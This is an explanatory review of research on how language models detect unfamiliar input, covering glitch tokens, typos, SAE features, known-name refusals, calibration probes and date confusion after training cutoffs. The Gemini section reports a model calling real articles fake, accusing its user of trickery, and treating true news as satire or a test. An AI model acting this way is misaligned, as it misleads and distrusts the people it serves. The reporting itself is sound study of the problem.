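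Tang and colleagues report much higher percentages than Land and Bartolo, but their tests differed, so the gap doesn't show that the problem has grown. A model can miscount the letters even in a token it was well trained on. On repetition alone, 9.1% of tokens failed in Llama 3.1 8B, while Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 0.4% in Llama 3 8B, which has the same number of tokens. Land and Bartolo counted a token only if its probability stayed below 1%, whereas Tang and colleagues counted any reply that wasn't an exact copy. Many of the extra failures are probably word fragments such as "rastructure", which appear in training inside longer words but rarely alone. Rumbelow and Watkins had already set aside 241 tokens of this kind as "merely confused". ChatGPT repeated "ignty", for example, as "sovereignty".

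Before text reaches the model, GlitchPatch replaces each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string. It searches for the best replacement for each token, and it fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens on average, compared with 24.6% to 70.7% for methods that change the model's activations or weights. The replacement also made the text after the token about 3.8% more predictable to the model. This suggests that the problem was usually the token rather than the string it spells. Given the single token "fortawesome", one model described a game about building forts, but when the text contained "fort awesome", it correctly described a library of icons.

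### Ordinary words split in unusual ways

Using different tokens for the same text works because models perform surprisingly well on token sequences they have never seen. A tokeniser always splits a given word the same way, so a model that learned " cat" as one token will not have seen it as a space followed by "c", "a" and "t". *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks with the words split at random or into single characters. The table shows how much of their normal performance the models kept.

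| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Base models, which have had only pre-training, were much worse at replying. When a request for a recipe was split into characters, one base model began its reply by saying how glad it was to hear "that you enjoy haviin gauests at your hoome". The model had understood part of the request, but it wrote as if the request were misspelled and continued in the same style. Zheng and colleagues found evidence that chat models also perceive the unusual splits as misspellings. Post-training teaches them to reply fluently whatever the user's spelling, and the most important part of that training was separating the request and the reply into two turns of a conversation.

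The base model's strange spelling is evidence that it registered something unusual about the input. A chat model can hold similar information without showing it, because its training discourages it from copying the user's mistakes. A fluent and correct reply therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to register the unusual input.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that this robustness varies greatly between languages, models and tasks, and that a stronger model isn't necessarily more robust.

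### Typos in a model that has never seen one

The small model in *At the Edge of Understanding* is a version of GPT-2 trained on 650 million single-character tokens from children's stories without typos. Using single characters matters because in an ordinary model a typo also changes how the tokeniser splits the word, which would make the input unusual in a second way.

The researchers, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, examined the model's hidden states with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second, smaller network that rewrites a hidden state x as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. It works in two steps:

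z = ReLU(W·x + b)

x̂ = D·z

The first step gives each feature a strength z, and ReLU turns negative strengths into zero. The second multiplies each strength by the feature's direction, a column of D, and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training the SAE penalises both the error of this approximation and the total strength of the features, so most strengths are zero for any one token. Here each hidden state had 512 numbers, and the SAE had 4,096 features.

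The researchers then changed one character in some of the words in 50 stories and counted the different features that became active over each story. The count rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words. *At the Edge of Understanding* reports that when every word had a typo, nearly 30% more features were active in the sixth of the model's eight layers than with the clean stories.

To measure how unusual an input is, the researchers combined two signs in an energy score:

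F(x) = ‖x − D·z‖² / s + Σ zᵢ · log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

The first term is the SAE's error in reconstructing the hidden state, divided by s, the median error on the training text, so a typical error gives a value of 1. The term is large if no combination of features can describe the hidden state well.

The second term depends on which features are active and how strongly. pᵢ is the fraction of training examples on which feature i was active. If a feature was active on 1% of them, its logarithm is log 99 ≈ 4.6, so a strength of 2 adds 9.2 to the score. A feature active on half the examples adds nothing, and one active on 90% subtracts 2.2 for each unit of strength. The logarithm is the surprisal of finding the feature active minus the surprisal of finding it inactive, and the term sums these differences over the active features, weighted by their strength.

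The average energy score was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 for the same stories with typos in half the words. With typos in 20% of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of clean text, so the score could not reliably be used to detect whether a single story had been altered. It had almost no correlation with entropy or Mahalanobis distance on the same texts (below 0.09 in absolute value), so it could be capturing something new or be mostly noise. Noise is less likely because, when the researchers fine-tuned the model on texts with typos, those with high energy scores reduced its final error by over 3% more than those with the lowest scores.

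The feature counts alone don't establish the paper's claim that the model infers "spurious concepts" from the typos. The researchers trained the SAE on hidden states from clean stories, and it may need more features to describe hidden states of a new kind. Typos also make a text more varied, because a word that appears five times may now have five spellings. A more varied story without typos might also activate more features. The result does show that typos alter the hidden states systematically, even though the model's training didn't teach it what a typo is.

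### Typos in larger models

The researchers also added typos to the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No typos | Typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3 | 86.5 |

In Llama, an SAE for layer 19 of 32 again showed more active features as the number of typos grew. For GPT-4o mini, raising the share of misspelled words from 5% to 75% reduced accuracy only to 68.8%, so more than half of the total loss came with the first few typos. If the model did worse mainly because it couldn't read the misspelled words, the loss should have grown more steadily. Memorisation may partly explain the pattern, since one typo is enough to make a question differ from a memorised copy. On a version of the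 test designed to exclude questions from training data, the effect of typos was similar but somewhat weaker.

GPT-5-thinking-nano is a small reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Most of this reasoning suggested that the model had detected the typo, yet its share of wrong answers rose by about half. A model can therefore recognise and describe a flaw in its input and still do worse because of it. Some typos remove information that no reader could recover, but detecting the typos may still have kept accuracy from falling further. Testing this would require comparing equally damaged questions on which the model did and did not mention the typo. The model's remarks about typos also don't show that it consulted its own hidden states, since anyone reading the question could see the misspelling.

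If the extra features harm performance, moving them back to normal should help. The researchers tested this on machine-made transcripts of spoken passages, which contain misheard and misspelled words. They fine-tuned Llama so that its features for a transcript resembled those for clean text. Llama then answered 58.3% of questions about the transcripts exactly right, up from 49.5%. However, its score on the clean passages also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%. Llama therefore probably improved mostly at this kind of question in general, rather than at handling unfamiliar input.

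### Hidden states on harder questions

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, report what looks like the opposite result. They studied the hidden state in the top layer at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, and found that harder tasks made it more concentrated, or sparse. Their main measure, Top-k Energy, is the share of the total squared size that the largest k% of the numbers in the hidden state account for:

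S(h) = Σ hᵢ² over the largest k% / Σ hᵢ² over all

Suppose a hidden state has ten numbers and k is 10, so only the largest number counts. If all ten are equal, S is 0.1. If one number is 3 and the other nine are 1, S is 9/18, or 0.5.

The concentration increased with each kind of difficulty that they tried:

- **Harder mathematics.** On MATH-500, whose problems come in five levels of difficulty, the correlation between level and concentration was above 0.89 for Qwen2.5-7B.
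- **More answer choices.** Adding five and then ten plausible wrong options to ten-option questions raised the concentration in almost every one of 14 subjects.
- **Contradictory information.** When the prompt contained a passage that contradicted what the model had learned, the share held by the largest 5% of numbers was about 0.06 higher than with a truthful passage.
- **Longer prompts.** The top layers became more concentrated as the background text grew from about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, while the middle layers hardly changed.

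Jin and colleagues warn that the effect is noisy on individual examples and becomes clear only over a whole dataset. They also tested 10,000 problems from the larger DeepMath-103K collection and again found a highly significant trend (p < 10⁻¹¹⁷). With that many problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce such a p-value, so one can infer little from it about how well the measure would work on a single prompt. The pattern was also less stable when the models wrote out their reasoning.

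To explain the effect, Jin and colleagues trained small transformers on facts about an artificial network of entities. In the largest one, hidden states first became more concentrated and then spread out again as the model learned the data. The researchers suggest that training spreads the representation of familiar input over many dimensions but does not do the same for unfamiliar input. But the differences between kinds of input were small. After 2,500 training steps, the largest 5% of values in the hidden states made up 29.6% of the total for memorised facts, 29.8% for new facts that followed familiar combinations of rules, and 30.1% for unfamiliar combinations. The smaller transformers showed no clear trend.

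### Why more features can go with more concentration

The two studies seem to disagree about whether unusual input makes a hidden state richer or sparser, but they measured different things.

| | *At the Edge of Understanding* | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Layer 6 of 8 in the small model, 19 of 32 in Llama | Top layer |
| Tokens | The whole text | The last token of the prompt |
| Quantity | Number of active SAE features | Share of the total held by the largest numbers |
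| Change to the input | Typos | Harder problems, more options, contradictions, longer prompts |

Even in a single hidden state, the number of active SAE features and the concentration can rise together, because each feature is a direction that usually involves many of the state's numbers. For example, three features in a hidden state with four numbers could be (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). If only the first is active, the hidden state is (1, 1, 0, 0), and its largest number accounts for half of the sum of squares. If all three are active, the hidden state is (3, 1, 1, 1), and its largest number accounts for 9/12, or 75%.

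### Separating difficulty from unfamiliarity

Jin and colleagues chose most of their tasks because they were hard, but a hard task can still be familiar. Developers commonly use competition problems to train models in mathematics, so a model may have seen many problems like the hardest ones in MATH-500. The experiment with small transformers used unfamiliar combinations of rules as its hard tasks, and accuracy fell from 81% on memorised facts to 38% on those combinations. The higher concentration could therefore reflect either difficulty or unfamiliarity.

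Several of the other tests also mix unfamiliarity with difficulty. A question with 20 options is both rarer and harder than one with ten. A false passage is unexpected if the model has learned the correct fact, but it also makes the right answer harder to choose. Typos are unfamiliar to the small model trained on children's stories, but they also remove information. A detector that responds to any of these inputs might be measuring how likely the model is to fail.

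Unfamiliar input can also be easier for a model than familiar input. Llama 3.1's tokeniser splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, as people do when they write 1,000,000. The model's accuracy on sums and differences of ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%, even though its tokeniser never splits numbers this way. Regrouping the digits should therefore raise a signal inside the model that tracks unfamiliarity and lower one that tracks difficulty.

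## Known and unknown names, and confidence before answering

The questions "Which sport does Michael Jordan play?" and "Which sport does Michael Batkin play?" differ only in the surname. Their wording is equally ordinary, but a model has learned a lot about Jordan and nothing about Batkin. If it answers the first question and declines the second, it must have some information about which names it has learned about.

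### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for this information in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and tested the model on facts about each one. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

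They then used sparse autoencoders to examine the hidden state at the last token of each name. To find features that respond to unknown names, they gave each feature a score:

separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

A feature that activates on 90% of unknown films and 5% of known films has a separation of 0.85 for films. The researchers ranked features by their lowest separation across the four types of name, which favours features that respond to unknown names in general over those that respond only to, say, obscure films.

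The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. One was active on invented names such as "Wilson Brown" (supposedly a basketball player), "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" (supposedly a Beatles song), and another on real ones such as "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". When the researchers tested 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, the unknown-name features were again more active.

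The unknown-name feature also responded to "Michael Joordan", an obvious misspelling of "Michael Jordan". For most names, an unfamiliar string and a failure to retrieve facts occur together, and the labels depended on what the model could recall, so it is unclear which of the two the feature tracks.

Steering showed that the model uses these features. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it declined to discuss without steering. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

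The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so some of the effect could come from disrupting the model. But the researchers also greatly reduced refusals without adding anything to the hidden states, by changing the model's weights so that no part of it could write in the unknown-name direction.

A likely mechanism involves some attention heads (the units that carry out attention) in the upper layers, which read the last token of a name and copy facts about it to the end of the prompt. These heads attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature made them attend less to known names too.

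The model was much worse at reporting which names it knew. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering moved this answer in the expected direction, but only slightly. Gemma 2 therefore encodes whether a name is known, and this affects whether it answers, but its direct reports are unreliable.

### A refusal that known names switch off

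In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied the same behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a more interpretable network with 30 million features to imitate the model's internal activity, then traced how the features influenced each other and the reply. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

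Without a chat template, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", a sensible guess for a model trained to continue text, since the next word is probably a sport. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku replied with an apology and a statement that it could find no record of such a person.

The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in any user-assistant conversation activate this group, so the model declines by default. Another group, for unfamiliar names, strengthens the "can't answer" group's activity and seems to be active by default whenever a name appears. In the question about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and let the model reply "Basketball".

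When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened these features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified". They also predicted that activating the unfamiliar-name features would make the model decline the question about Jordan, but it did not. Most interventions had to be very strong compared with normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

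If this account is right, Haiku can decline to answer without detecting that "Batkin" is unusual, because refusal is the default and the name doesn't switch it off. This behaviour is useful, but it doesn't require the model to compare the name with what it expected to see, so it is weak evidence that the model has expectations in the more demanding sense.

Post-training probably built this behaviour from mechanisms the base model already had. Ferrando and colleagues found their features in the base version of Gemma 2, which was not trained to decline questions, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat version.

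### Familiar names with unknown facts

A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, it said it could not confidently name one.

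Several of the "known answer" features were active for the question about Karpathy, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan. Suppressing them enough made Haiku decline to answer. It had apparently invented its answer because the name was familiar, though it hadn't learned the fact. Models may therefore be most likely to invent answers about moderately famous people, whose names they recognise but whose details they haven't learned. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) makes a related general claim, that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its output is true.

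Some features do seem more closely related to whether the answer is correct. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones in the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model. The best one separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on statements that something was unknown or undisclosed, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

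### Traces of how often a fact occurred in training

A model presumably recognises names because they appeared often in its pre-training data. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined how frequency affects the way a model represents facts. They used 24 kinds of fact, each linking a subject to an object, as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" links "Miles Davis" to "trumpet".

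Between the subject and the prediction of the object, the model performs many complicated steps. For some kinds of fact, however, a single linear formula is a good approximation:

o ≈ W·s + b

Here s is the hidden state for the subject in a middle layer, and o is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the object. The researchers estimated W and b from eight examples of each kind of fact. To test a formula, they used it to edit the hidden state for one subject so that the model would predict another subject's object, such as the guitar as Miles Davis's instrument. The share of successful edits is the formula's causality score.

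They then counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the roughly 2 trillion tokens used to train OLMo. The average count for a kind of fact had a correlation of 0.82 with its causality score. In OLMo 7B, the average score passed 0.9 once subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo 1B. It didn't matter when in training the facts appeared.

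A model can also correctly recall facts that don't fit a linear formula. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and the causality score for them was 44%. Yet OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples.

Merullo and colleagues also trained a regression model to estimate how often a word or name appeared in a language model's training data from how well the linear formula worked. For kinds of fact left out of the regression's training, its estimate for the object was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. Estimates based on the language model's output probabilities and accuracy were that close about 30 percentage points less often. A regression fitted to OLMo also worked on GPT-J, with 65% of estimates within a factor of ten, compared with 42% for estimates based on the outputs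 and 31% for always guessing the average.

The estimates of how often a subject and object appeared together were barely better than guessing the average. Individual estimates could also be far off. "Princess Diana" occurred 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and only 131 when it was Prince Harry.

A model's internal computations therefore contain traces of frequency that are hard to find in its output. But the researchers extracted these traces by running the model on many examples and editing its hidden states, which the model can't do while it answers a question. Frequent mentions may well be why the known-name features are active, but this experiment did not measure those features.

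### Calibration

Whether a model recognises a name is nearly a yes-or-no question, but users often want to know how likely an answer is to be right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right.

Suppose a chatbot answers 200 questions. It gives 100 of its answers a confidence of 90%, and 80 of these are right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 60%, and 60 are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between accuracy and confidence:

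(|0.80 − 0.90| + |0.60 − 0.60|) / 2 = 0.05

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. If a chatbot reports 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. A chatbot that reports 30% confidence for every right answer and 10% for every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but if half its answers are right, its calibration error is (0.7 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.4.

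Calibration also depends on the questions. If the chatbot that always reports 70% confidence gets only 40% of a new kind of question right, its calibration error rises from zero to 0.3, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Good calibration on familiar questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones.

### Models trained to predict their own success

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they knew the answer. They call this estimate P(IK), for the probability that "I know". They had a model answer each trivia question 30 times and used the fraction of right answers as the target for that question, so 20 right answers gave a target of 20/30, or about 0.67. They then added an extra output to the network and fine-tuned all of it to predict these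 targets from the question alone.

The table shows the AUROC of P(IK) for a model with 52 billion parameters. The version in the last column was trained on the tasks in the first four rows, so the school mathematics problems were new to both versions.

| Questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Supplying the last word of a story passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
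| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The model trained only on trivia did very well on arithmetic but not much better than guessing on story passages. It was often poorly calibrated on new tasks, usually because its confidence was too low.

P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for any model rather than what this particular model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same design, A and B, with different pre-training data. On questions only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions only B answered correctly, A's average was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model was more confident about the questions it could answer, but only by five to seven percentage points, so general difficulty probably accounts for most of the score.

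They also trained each model to predict the other's success, to test for privileged access, which is knowledge about oneself that an equally informed outsider could not infer. B predicted its own success slightly better than A predicted it, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. Both predicted A's success equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863.

### Newer probes before the answer

More recent studies usually leave the model unchanged and train a probe on its hidden states. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would decline to answer after writing out its reasoning. Their probe made a prediction only when it was confident, which was on about 15% of questions in one collection and 44% in another. More than 90% of these predictions were right.

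The same approach failed to predict whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong. Ashok and May explain that predicting these errors would require knowledge the model lacks. A hidden state can contain an early version of the decision to abstain, but if the model has learned something false, its hidden states may look the same as if it had learned something true.

Other probes do predict wrong answers, at least on the kind of question they were trained on. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, tested three sizes of Qwen3 on trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions. They trained a probe together with a few extra vectors, which they inserted into the model's input to make its hidden states more informative. For the largest model, the method raised the AUROC on trivia from 0.755 to 0.868 when it read the hidden states after the answer. In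 eight of the nine combinations of model and question type, the method applied before the answer still beat an ordinary probe that could use the answer.

The probes transferred badly, however. The researchers trained probes for Gemma 3 12B on two of the three question types and tested them on the third. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.63, with or without the extra vectors. Mrykhin and Malykh suggest that the collections differ too much in answer format and kinds of mistake. For example, a probe may learn which sorts of trivia question the model tends to get wrong, which doesn't help with arithmetic.

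They also used probes on one model's hidden states to assess another model's answers to trivia questions. Probes generally did best on answers from their own model. But for any given set of answers, the largest model's probe usually did best, whether or not that model had written them. Much of what these probes detect may therefore be the difficulty of the question or the plausibility of the answer, which can also be assessed using a different capable model.

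### What hidden states add to the output

An outsider can learn a lot from a model's output, such as how probable its tokens were and whether it gives the same answer when asked again. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add to this. They combined five kinds of information into one strong baseline:

- which answer the model gave
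- the answer's length and format
- its full text
- token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers and, for one of the tasks, stated confidence
- the text of the prompt

They then added a score from a probe on the hidden states and compared the AUROC for detecting errors. The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and both tasks were about cybersecurity. In one, the model had to recall the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness from its description. An answer counted as an error if the number did not exist. The other task used multiple-choice questions.

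In the study's main results, hidden states added about 0.004 on the recall task and 0.039 on the multiple-choice task. These gains were reliably above zero, but the hidden states evidently contained much of the same information as the output.

The recall task left little room for improvement. For Qwen, the catalogue numbers in the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, presumably because the model kept inventing the same ones. The multiple-choice result is therefore more informative. Li and colleagues also read the hidden states at the answer tokens, so their figures do not measure how much a probe could add before the model replies, when most of the output information is not yet available.

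### Truth probes on reworded statements

Some probes classify statements as true or false instead of predicting errors in a model's own answers. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether such probes still work when the wording is unusual. They altered statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, translating them into French or Spanish, or changing the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*. They also negated statements, which makes true ones false.

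They trained new probes on each altered version. A probe trained on clean text can fail on typos even if the model still separates true statements from false ones. But if a probe trained on misspelt statements also fails, the separation itself has probably weakened.

On simple, unaltered statements about subjects such as cities and animals, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as typos or changes in punctuation or word order made the statements less predictable to the model. Translation lowered it even more, although the translated statements had about the same perplexity as the originals. Negation did not lower it. The decline was just as steep for questions that the model answered correctly in their normal form. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model compared, was the least robust.

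The probes used only the hidden state at the last token, and changing the word order or language also changes which word comes last, which might explain part of the decline. But Haller and colleagues saw a steeper decline when they asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each statement was true and used the probabilities of its answer, so the probe's position can't be the whole explanation.

A probe that only distinguishes true from false cannot mark a statement as unfamiliar. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a probe that also allows for statements about which the model has no knowledge. This would help with an obscure fact, but a misspelt statement of a well-known fact would still belong under "true".

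### Being unable to answer and meeting a new kind of input

Being unable to answer a question is different from not having met that kind of input before, and either can be true without the other. Kadavath and colleagues give an example of an ordinary question that a model can't answer: "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" Questions like this are common in quizzes, but the 52-billion-parameter model estimated its chance of getting it right at only 18%.

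When the researchers put an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, even though they had trained P(IK) only on questions without articles and the longer prompt was therefore less like its training data. In this case, the score tracked whether the model could answer rather than how familiar the prompt was.

The opposite case is a question like "Of France, the capital what is?" Few people write like this, but a current chatbot will almost certainly answer "Paris". A chatbot that could report only gaps in its knowledge would have nothing to report here, despite the odd wording. The regrouped sums in the previous section are a more extreme example, because the unfamiliar format made Llama more accurate.

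A user who sees only a low confidence score can't tell whether the model doesn't know the answer or the kind of input is new to it. P(IK) is the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer. After training on trivia, it was low on almost all the story passages, whether or not the model could supply the missing word. Training on such passages largely fixed this, so the new format had probably lowered the score even where the model knew the answer.

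Haiku's refusal to name a sport for Michael Batkin is clearly a case of "I cannot answer this". It also depends on an unfamiliar name in the input, so it comes closer to input awareness than a detector built by an outsider does. But the question is still an ordinary message, since people often ask chatbots about someone unfamiliar to the model.

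## Documents dated after the model's training data end

People always use a chatbot after its training cutoff, the date its training data end, so someone will eventually show it a document written since then, such as a report on an election whose result is not in its training data. The report's language is ordinary, but its date and some of its content are new to the model. Several of Google's Gemini models have openly reacted to such documents, often wrongly.

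### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it that the year was 2025. The model insisted that it was still 2024. According to his account, which *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes, he kept giving it articles and images from 2025 and it kept calling them fake. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were machine-generated and listed the "dead giveaways". It also cited tiny details in Google Image Search thumbnails as signs that they were AI-generated, and it accused Karpathy of trying to trick it.

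Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to switch on the search tool. With search on, the model looked up the news and accepted the date. "My internal clock was wrong," it wrote, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. It added that its pre-training data had ended in 2024. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the model also apologised and commented on 2025 events, including the Super Bowl. Karpathy suspects he had an earlier version with an outdated system prompt, so the released product might have accepted the date sooner.

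This reaction was visible in the model's output, so detecting it didn't require a probe. The articles conflicted with what the model had learned, and it responded to the conflict at length, which is an expectation in the demanding sense. But it attributed the conflict to the documents instead of its own outdated knowledge. If it had replied that the articles were probably written after its training data ended, it would have correctly reported an out-of-distribution input.

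The model's later explanation is weak evidence of privileged access. By then it had seen the true date, and anyone who knows how developers make chatbots could have worked out that its training data ended earlier.

### Why more articles did not help

The model had two explanations to choose between. Either it was 2025 and the articles were real, or it was 2024 and the user was faking them. For any new piece of evidence E, Bayes' rule gives

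P(real | E) / P(fake | E) = P(real) / P(fake) · P(E | real) / P(E | fake)

A determined hoaxer would produce articles as easily as an honest user, so the last ratio is about 1, and ten more articles barely change the odds. A search result is better evidence because the user can't easily forge it. If the result is 1,000 times as likely when the year is 2025, starting odds of 1 to 100 become 10 to 1.

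On this analysis, the main mistake was in the starting odds. Developers need months to train, test and release a model, so a model whose data end in 2024 will very likely be in use in 2025 or later and should expect documents from after its cutoff. This is how a careful reasoner would treat the evidence, but nobody has shown that Gemini computes anything like these odds.

### True news read as satire, simulation or a test

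The problem continued after the release. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from 12 February 2026, published excerpts from Gemini 3.0 Pro's reasoning, which users can open separately from the reply, that show how the model interpreted current information.

| Question | How the reasoning interpreted the information |
|---|---|
| Who leads the US Department of War? | "alternate reality or satire" |
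| Which language models are at the frontier? | Speculation about fictional future models, such as GPT-5.2 |
| What about the vice president hosting a talk show from the White House? | Simulated search results, probably part of a test |
| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | A request for predictions, a fictional setting or a wrongly set clock |

In these cases the model had search results, and in the third its prompt also gave the correct date, which the model took as further evidence that it was being tested. Search, which ended Karpathy's argument, therefore doesn't always help. A search result is strong evidence only if nobody could have faked it, and a tester could fake the search tool as well as the articles.

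The replies were nearly always reasonable. For the first question, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, and nothing in its reply showed that it had taken the news for satire. A test based only on replies can therefore miss a reaction this strong.

Other users did see the effects. In a forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, they complained that the earlier model treated newer dates as typos, which led one of them to look for errors that didn't exist. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a user showed the model a log with a date in 2026, and it concluded that the log had a bug. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user accepted the model's offer to add references to a website and found that none of the links worked. These are anecdotes, but Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* similarly warns that the model may fall back on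 its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts. The guide recommends stating that the supplied text is the only source of truth.

If a model's training text ends in 2024, nearly every passage in it that treats 2026 as the present is fiction, a forecast or a mistake. A model that learned this pattern and applied it to real news from 2026 would conclude that the news was satire, a forecast or a typo, as in the table. This can't be the full explanation, however, because other models with similar pre-training data accept such documents more readily.

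### How Gemini models pass on date confusion

Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for the cause in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example replies. The team's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal research update from June 2026, defines date confusion as scepticism, in the model's reasoning or its reply, that the year really is 2026. To measure it, the team gave models 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026, and another model judged whether each response expressed this scepticism.

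Gemini 3 Flash showed date confusion after SFT on Gemini's own data, but Olmo 3 did not after SFT on Olmo's data. The two models differ in their pre-training, their SFT prompts and the replies to those prompts, and any of these differences might explain the result.

To separate the possible causes, the team took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and prepared four sets of replies: the original set, which two other models had written, and one new set each from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They trained the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set. Date confusion persisted with the replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro but not with the original Olmo replies, and the results with Kimi and GLM also pointed to the replies as the cause. The starting model and the prompts were the same each time, so neither could explain the difference.

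When the team mixed Gemini's and Olmo's replies at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. They then looked at the 734 prompts where either reply mentioned a date.

| The 734 date prompts | The other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's replies | Olmo's replies | Present |
| Olmo's replies | Gemini's replies | Absent |
| Removed | Gemini's replies | Almost unchanged |

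The last row is surprising because developers often try to remove a behaviour by deleting the training examples that seem to teach it. Here the team deleted the 7% of prompts that mattered most, and this did almost nothing, while replacing the replies worked. A likely reason is that Olmo's replies taught the model another way of treating dates, whereas after the deletion it still learned the old way from Gemini's other replies.

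How those other replies pass on the trait is unclear. They might contain mild doubts about dates that the filter missed. Or the model might infer from them what sort of assistant it is supposed to be and adopt the doubts as part of that character. A third possibility is that a model picks up traits from unrelated text written by a model with the same initial weights, but Google DeepMind considers this less likely because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights.

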